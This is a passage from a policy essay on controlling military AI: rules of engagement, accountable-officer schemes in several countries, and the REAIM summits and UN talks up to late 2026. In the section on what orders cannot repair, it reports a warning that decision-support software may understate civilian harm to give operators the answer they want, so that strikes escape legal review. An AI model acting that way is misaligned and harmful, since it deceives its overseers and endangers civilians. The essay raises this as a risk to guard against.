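Software could enforce some of these rules. In the 2023 working paper, Vestner describes ROE as a framework that engineers could program into a system so that it would not act outside its zone. In the 2024 post, he addresses the same limit to operators. A force would want both, because software can keep a system inside its zone more reliably than a tired officer can, but it can't make the officer think for ten minutes.

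### Are ROE the right instrument?

In November 2024 the Asser Institute invited fifteen soldiers, technical specialists and researchers to draft rules of engagement (ROE) for a fictional AI system. Its announcement, *DILEMA-ELSA Lab Workshop on Rules of Engagement for Military AI* (2024), argues persuasively that a few short instructions may help commanders and operators more than a long technical document, because many of them lack the background to understand an AI system's weaknesses. The authority that issues the ROE can also forbid using a system in conditions where nobody has tested it, or where operational pressure would foreseeably lead staff to trust it too much.

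The experts were less sure of rules of engagement (ROE) than Vestner is. According to their policy brief, *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (Asser Institute, 2025), they agreed that ROE remain "foundational" but that AI's complexity and unpredictability may require something new. The brief recommends AI-specific directives adapted to their context, which may draw on several existing kinds of military instrument. In its summary, *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025), the institute adds that forces need thorough risk assessments and continuing training for operators.

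This disagreement is mainly about where to put the controls. Vestner allows ROE to refer to manuals and directives for the details, but he sees ROE as a potential "core instrument". The Asser Institute gives priority to AI-specific directives, and it is probably right to do so. ROE are useful to soldiers because they are short, and the nine sample rules above would not fit on a soldier's card. The ROE could state whether and where a force may use the system and who may approve a strike, and a separate directive could contain figures such as the ten minutes and the seven in twenty. Boddens Hosang, a Dutch defence ministry lawyer writing in a personal capacity, takes a middle position. He thinks that classic ROE can work for new technology but may eventually have to become specific to each weapon.

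General-purpose models make the list of permitted tasks more important. A classifier does one job, but staff can use the same large language model to summarise reports and to rank targets. In his working paper, published in January 2023, Vestner could still say that only narrow, task-specific AI existed. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) reports that no clear rules of engagement for generative AI had yet appeared. Some may exist in secret.

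National rules also bind only a state's own forces, so one army's ROE do not restrain its opponent. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, see existing military procedures as useful tools for governing AI but point out that their strength differs from state to state. States harmonise these procedures only as far as doing so brings a military advantage, for example within an alliance.

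### What orders cannot repair

Ordering an officer to check an AI system's suggestion doesn't ensure that the officer has good information for the check. If the officer and the system rely on the same faulty intelligence, the check will only confirm the mistake.

Some failures could get around the sample rules. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank IAPS, warns that such software may give operators the answers they want, for instance by understating expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would get in the way of the mission. Under the sample rules, only strikes with expected civilian harm go to the brigade commander and the lawyer. If staff relied on the software's estimate, an underestimate could keep a strike from reaching either of them. Staff would therefore have to estimate the harm some other way. IAPS also fears that a system trained to follow existing doctrine will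 do badly against irregular tactics, and that software may keep recommending escalation because it gives too little weight to political consequences. The rules would not catch escalation, because each strike could be lawful and carefully checked.

Over-reliance is the problem Vestner describes best. He thinks armed forces are unlikely to let AI systems formally give orders to soldiers. But staff who receive fast, complex recommendations may not question them, have time to assess them or understand how the system reached them. If they act on the recommendations anyway, the system "de facto issues orders to humans". Soldiers lower in the chain of command, who get their instructions on a screen, may not know whether a person or a program wrote them. Vestner wants doctrine and directives to make this transparent. He sees a similar risk in planning, where a commander with too many machine-generated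 options may use more AI to choose the important ones and become even more dependent on it.

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) calls this kind of arrangement "distributed agency" and describes a spectrum on which either the human or the machine can have the larger role. Neither a rule that a human must decide nor the ten-minute rule settles where on that spectrum a headquarters ends up, since an officer can spend ten minutes on a decision and still defer to the machine. A force would learn more by adding known civilian vehicles to the queue during exercises and counting how many its officers approve.

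Sometimes nobody understands an AI system well enough to say when it will fail. Rewording an order can't fix that, but rules of engagement can still bar the system from any task where a mistake would kill someone. This may be their most useful function.

### Who is accountable, and who gets training?

Vestner has published very little on who should train operators or supervise the arrangement. GCSP's list of Geneva Process publications contains no brief on national governance structures or training. In his texts on ROE, he discusses who has the authority to approve or change something. He also suggests a code of conduct or model ROE for operators of AI systems used in targeting, but drafts neither. He doesn't specify what operators should learn, who should certify them or which office should investigate when the rules fail, so defence ministries have had to work this out for themselves.

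The United States started early, issuing the Department of Defense's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022. The Pathway broke the department's RAI tenets into tasks and assigned them to offices. One tenet concerned a trained workforce. The Pathway's standing is now uncertain, because Hegseth's January 2026 order to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy presumably covers it. Its effect was already uneven, as the GAO's survey of project officials showed.

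NATO created a Data and AI Review Board in 2022, which Vestner mentions only briefly. Allies tasked it with developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A common standard would help allies who share systems. But the board does not command troops, and each ally remains responsible for how its own forces use AI.

Britain has the most detailed structure on public record. Under JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, seventeen parts of the defence organisation, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) says these officers must ensure their organisation has suitable processes, training and ways to escalate problems. Each submits an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. An ethics panel has also advised the ministry since 2021 and had met ten times by the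 time of the report. Its experts come from defence, academia, industry and civil society, and include critics.

The senior officers are accountable for the process, not for any particular system. They don't test or certify AI, and they aren't responsible for its operational deployment. Teams manage most risks locally and pass only the more significant ones upwards. That is a reasonable way to run a large ministry, but it means the "Responsible AI" officer is not to blame if a strike goes wrong.

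Training is further behind. Over half the organisations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some of the rest may not need it yet, since a minority report that they are not using AI. Technical experts sometimes support the senior officers alongside their main jobs, but the UK Ministry of Defence sees a need for dedicated teams. It also favours having working-level officers in military units spread guidance and report incidents, much as safety officers do. The ministry describes its implementation as "at a formative stage". This is believable, and more candid than its claim in the same report that governance already matches the level of AI activity.

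Expertise matters for buyers as well as operators. SIPRI warns that if individual units buy their own AI, officials who know enough to see through industry hype may not review the decision. A unit could then buy an unsuitable product, even if it writes good ROE for using it.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026, requires a named Accountable Officer for every AI capability at each stage of its life. This officer must document and accept the system's risks and limitations, choose a suitable form of human control, and ensure that users receive training in proportion to the risk. When the capability moves between stages, such as from acquisition into service, the department must record the transfer of accountability, and the outgoing officer must pass on what is known about the system's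 limits. Officers can delegate tasks but not their accountability. The Defence AI Centre is to develop ways to monitor compliance, and parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General provide outside scrutiny.

The handover rule is the best idea in these national policies, because knowledge about a system's weaknesses easily gets lost between the engineers who tested it and the unit that receives it. The policy is much vaguer about training and sets no minimum content, test or refresher interval. It also does not make clear who becomes the Accountable Officer in combat. The department's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who look after equipment and do not normally approve strikes. Under the policy, all officials also remain accountable for their own decisions, but a soldier cannot tell from this how much checking is enough.

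An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, examines what standard applies when a soldier has only seconds to decide whether to act on a recommendation from a coalition partner's AI tool. It finds no settled answer, but offers five draft procedures for units to use until formal doctrine catches up. A soldier in that position has no time for a ten-minute check, so somebody has to decide beforehand which targets, if any, soldiers may attack on an AI tool's recommendation alone.

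## Can states agree on responsible military AI?

Since 2023 states have tried to agree on common principles, first at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and later at the United Nations as well. Vestner has followed these talks in four articles for the website Just Security, one with François-Blouin and three with Simon Cleobury, who heads GCSP's work on arms control and disarmament. In 2023 he was hopeful about the summits, but by mid-2026 the United States had turned against the project and he was looking mainly to the UN.

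### The Hague, 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit, which brought about 2,000 people from governments, industry, universities and civil society to The Hague in February 2023. Eighty states joined a closed roundtable, and 57 states, including China, the United States, Britain and France, endorsed a Call to Action. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. In Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, Vestner and François-Blouin report that the Call committed these states to little more than continuing their dialogue and sharing knowledge and good practices.

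The United States used the occasion to present its own, more demanding text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which had twelve guidelines. States that joined would comply with international law, conduct legal reviews, keep appropriate levels of human judgement and build in safeguards. Senior officials would oversee high-consequence systems such as weapons. Each state would also publicly describe its commitment and encourage others to join. Like the Call, the Declaration was politically rather than legally binding.

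Vestner and François-Blouin concluded that responsible AI had "gone global". That fairly described the attention it was getting, since the term had until then been used mostly by the United States and NATO. The authors were less sure that the new supporters wanted the same thing. Most of the panel organisers and prominent speakers came from Western countries and their partners. China might help to define responsible AI or might look for a different way to regulate military AI, and it was unclear whether the United States would compromise with China over the Declaration.

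They also wondered whether states that want a ban on LAWS would see the summit as a help or a threat. Austria, Brazil and South Africa did not endorse the Call. A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty to ban such weapons.

### Seoul and A Coruña

Vestner and Cleobury expected steady but limited progress from the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. In Just Security's *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*, they reported that 35 countries, including China, had already agreed on the outcome document, a "Blueprint for Action", which would contain some first commitments but no call to negotiate regulation. The organisers hoped that Brazil, India and South Africa would also join. Vestner and Cleobury thought the summit might bring together states that disagreed about regulation and spur other talks,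 but they conceded that many still saw REAIM as a mainly Western initiative.

Over 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint, slightly more than before. China had helped negotiate the draft but did not endorse it. The text mostly called for more dialogue, but according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, China objected mainly to one specific commitment, on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

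Vestner and Cleobury wrote that article just before the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. They wrote that the Blueprint's twenty actions came with little detail on how to carry them out, and they expected the next document, "Pathways for Action", to focus on implementation. The organisers could draw on *Responsible by Design*, a September 2025 report from an expert commission that the Dutch government had set up.

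The authors worried most about the United States. It had voted against a UN resolution on military AI in October 2025, after supporting an earlier one, and work on its own Political Declaration had stopped, even though 54 states had joined by September 2024. They called this a "paradigm shift" for REAIM. No major military power was now strongly engaged, and they thought China was unlikely to step in. That made it harder to reach a "norm cascade", the stage at which so many states have accepted a standard that the rest tend to follow. Still, they thought the summit could take over the practical work the Americans had abandoned, such as comparing how different forces put principles into effect.

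Judging by the article, the result was worse than expected. Reuters reported on 5 February that only 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed the document, and that the United States and China had both declined.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | over 60 | yes | no |
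| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways for Action | 35 | no | no |

The American change of policy directly explains only one of the missing signatures. Some governments may have been reluctant to sign without the United States, and others may have found a document about implementation harder to accept than one about dialogue. Vestner and Cleobury do not discuss the drop in signatories in their next article, published in July 2026. They should have, because a summit is a poor place to make norms if most participants won't endorse its document, even if it is useful as a conference.

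### The move to the United Nations

Before the Seoul summit, Vestner and Cleobury predicted that its hosts would take the subject to the UN General Assembly, and the hosts did so within weeks. In resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, the Assembly put military AI on its agenda and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and civil society and write a report, but it did not start negotiations. Earlier UN talks had dealt only with LAWS, so UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the resolution a "landmark" in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*.

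The Secretary-General's report recommended a dedicated process open to all states. The Netherlands and South Korea then sponsored a second resolution, 80/58, under which states would meet in Geneva for three days of informal exchanges. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch representative told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint" and that 63 states were already co-sponsors.

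The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Delegates covered many topics familiar from REAIM and the LAWS talks, but Vestner and Cleobury report in Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* that the essential question was what kind of process should come next. Most states wanted a new UN process. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member state can join. Several added that it would need specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

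### One forum, and the obstacles to it

Vestner and Cleobury support this idea because the existing talks are scattered. A group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has discussed LAWS since 2016, but only the convention's 128 parties can vote there. REAIM covers more kinds of AI but has left out Russia. The Political Declaration is dormant. They argue that with so many venues, states risk confusion and lose momentum. A working group that produced recommendations on particular military uses of AI could serve as a "center of gravity", though they accept that no single body will cover the whole subject.

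The largest obstacle is the attitude of the major powers. The United States voted against resolution 80/58, arguing that it would grossly violate national sovereignty for the UN to determine the future of AI, and did not attend the exchanges. Russia also voted against the resolution but did attend. It called REAIM "destructive" and insisted that any dialogue work by consensus and include all the major powers. It proposed holding the talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, whose formal work the United States had blocked earlier in the year. Vestner and Cleobury suspect that this proposal was mischief. China voted in favour and supports a new process, but Vestner and Cleobury expect it to be cautious about anything that would limit its own forces.

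They respond to the American absence by arguing that a forum is universal if every state can join, even if some don't. This works as a defence of the forum's legitimacy, but recommendations on targeting software won't achieve much if the states with the most advanced software ignore them. The American boycott is not quite complete, however. UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security in June, and its head, Robin Geiss, said all five major nuclear powers had helped fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

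Timing was another difficulty. The Assembly's disarmament committee would meet in October 2026, but the parties to the weapons convention would not settle the future of the LAWS talks until November. States could start a new process in October without knowing whether it would duplicate the LAWS talks, or wait and lose time. Many delegations were also tired. UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber operations and outer space already take up much of the disarmament calendar, and states of every size struggle to take part properly.

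Vestner and Cleobury suggest that a consensus requirement might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, because either could block a result it disliked. But in the earlier articles, the consensus rule is a reason to move talks out of the weapons convention and into the Assembly, which decides by vote. Requiring consensus may be reasonable for a group that only writes recommendations, since the United States and Russia would disregard any they opposed. It would be a bad choice for a treaty, because two opponents could stop a hundred willing states from making rules for themselves.

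### The case for a treaty

Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance of campaign groups, rejects the voluntary approach. It called the commitments made in The Hague weak and said the initiatives lacked political vision. In a 2025 statement to the disarmament committee, it called on states to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026, the deadline set by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) makes the same demand and cites support for a General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

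The history of the Political Declaration is good evidence for the campaigners' case. The United States wrote it, persuaded 54 states to join and stopped working on it after a change of administration. A government can abandon a treaty too, but it normally has to give formal notice, and other states can hold it to its legal obligations until it leaves.

Vestner and François-Blouin report that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned whether responsible AI would inevitably fail to prevent unethical uses of military AI and their consequences. Even if states kept every promise, an army could test a system thoroughly, make its outputs traceable, name an accountable officer and then use it in a campaign that kills far too many civilians.

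The articles by Vestner and his co-authors support two replies to Russell, although they do not answer him directly. First, a treaty on LAWS would probably not cover systems like Lavender, which leave the decision to a person, or the use of AI in planning and logistics. REAIM put decision-support systems and nuclear risks on the agenda alongside autonomous weapons. Second, voluntary commitments can prepare the way for binding ones. In 2023 Vestner and François-Blouin thought responsible AI might lead to industry standards, national regulations and eventually binding instruments. In 2024 Vestner and Cleobury expected ideas from REAIM to feed into the Assembly's work, including on LAWS.

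The argument about scope is the better of the two, and it gives campaigners a reason to want more than a LAWS treaty. The hope that soft commitments will become binding was plausible in 2023, but little supports it so far, since three summits have led to no binding rule and the third attracted fewer endorsements than the first. Neither argument answers Russell's point, because procedures can reveal that a system is unreliable but can't make a government use a reliable one decently. For that, states need limits on what they may do with AI, whether in existing IHL or in new law.

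The campaigners' route has also been slow. A decade of expert talks on LAWS has not produced a treaty, and a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined it. States can pursue both routes at once, as Vestner recommends, but he and Cleobury are right that diplomats have limited time.

### What states decided in late 2026

The disarmament committee chose not to wait for the LAWS talks. On 30 October it adopted a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, which sounds more regular than the June exchanges but weaker than the working group Vestner and Cleobury want.

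Three weeks later the parties to the weapons convention agreed to start drafting an instrument on LAWS over the next two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban, but the conference did not agree to them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. Before the conference, the United States favoured a non-binding instrument and Russia called it premature to develop any restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

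After this outcome, states will probably take longer to set up a single forum. In February Vestner and Cleobury reasoned that if the LAWS experts got less than a full mandate to negotiate a treaty, many states would try to pursue one through the General Assembly. They thought those states would then be unlikely to accept a second formal process on military AI in general. The experts now have a mandate to draft a text, but whether it will be a treaty is undecided. States that want a ban may wait for the draft or turn to the Assembly. Either way, a broad working group on military AI has to compete with LAWS for attention until 2028.

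Kenya is to host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, the first in Africa. Etyang (2026), in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*, reports that Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wants it to focus on putting responsible AI into practice through measures such as capacity building and institutional readiness. Some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last summit, and Vestner and Cleobury say the organisers must now work out what REAIM adds to the UN talks. They suggest giving countries of the Global South better access to the companies that build the technology. Kenya will have competition in this too, because UNIDIR announced its own forum in October to bring together people from "every relevant sector" and is consulting defence technology companies on voluntary guidelines.
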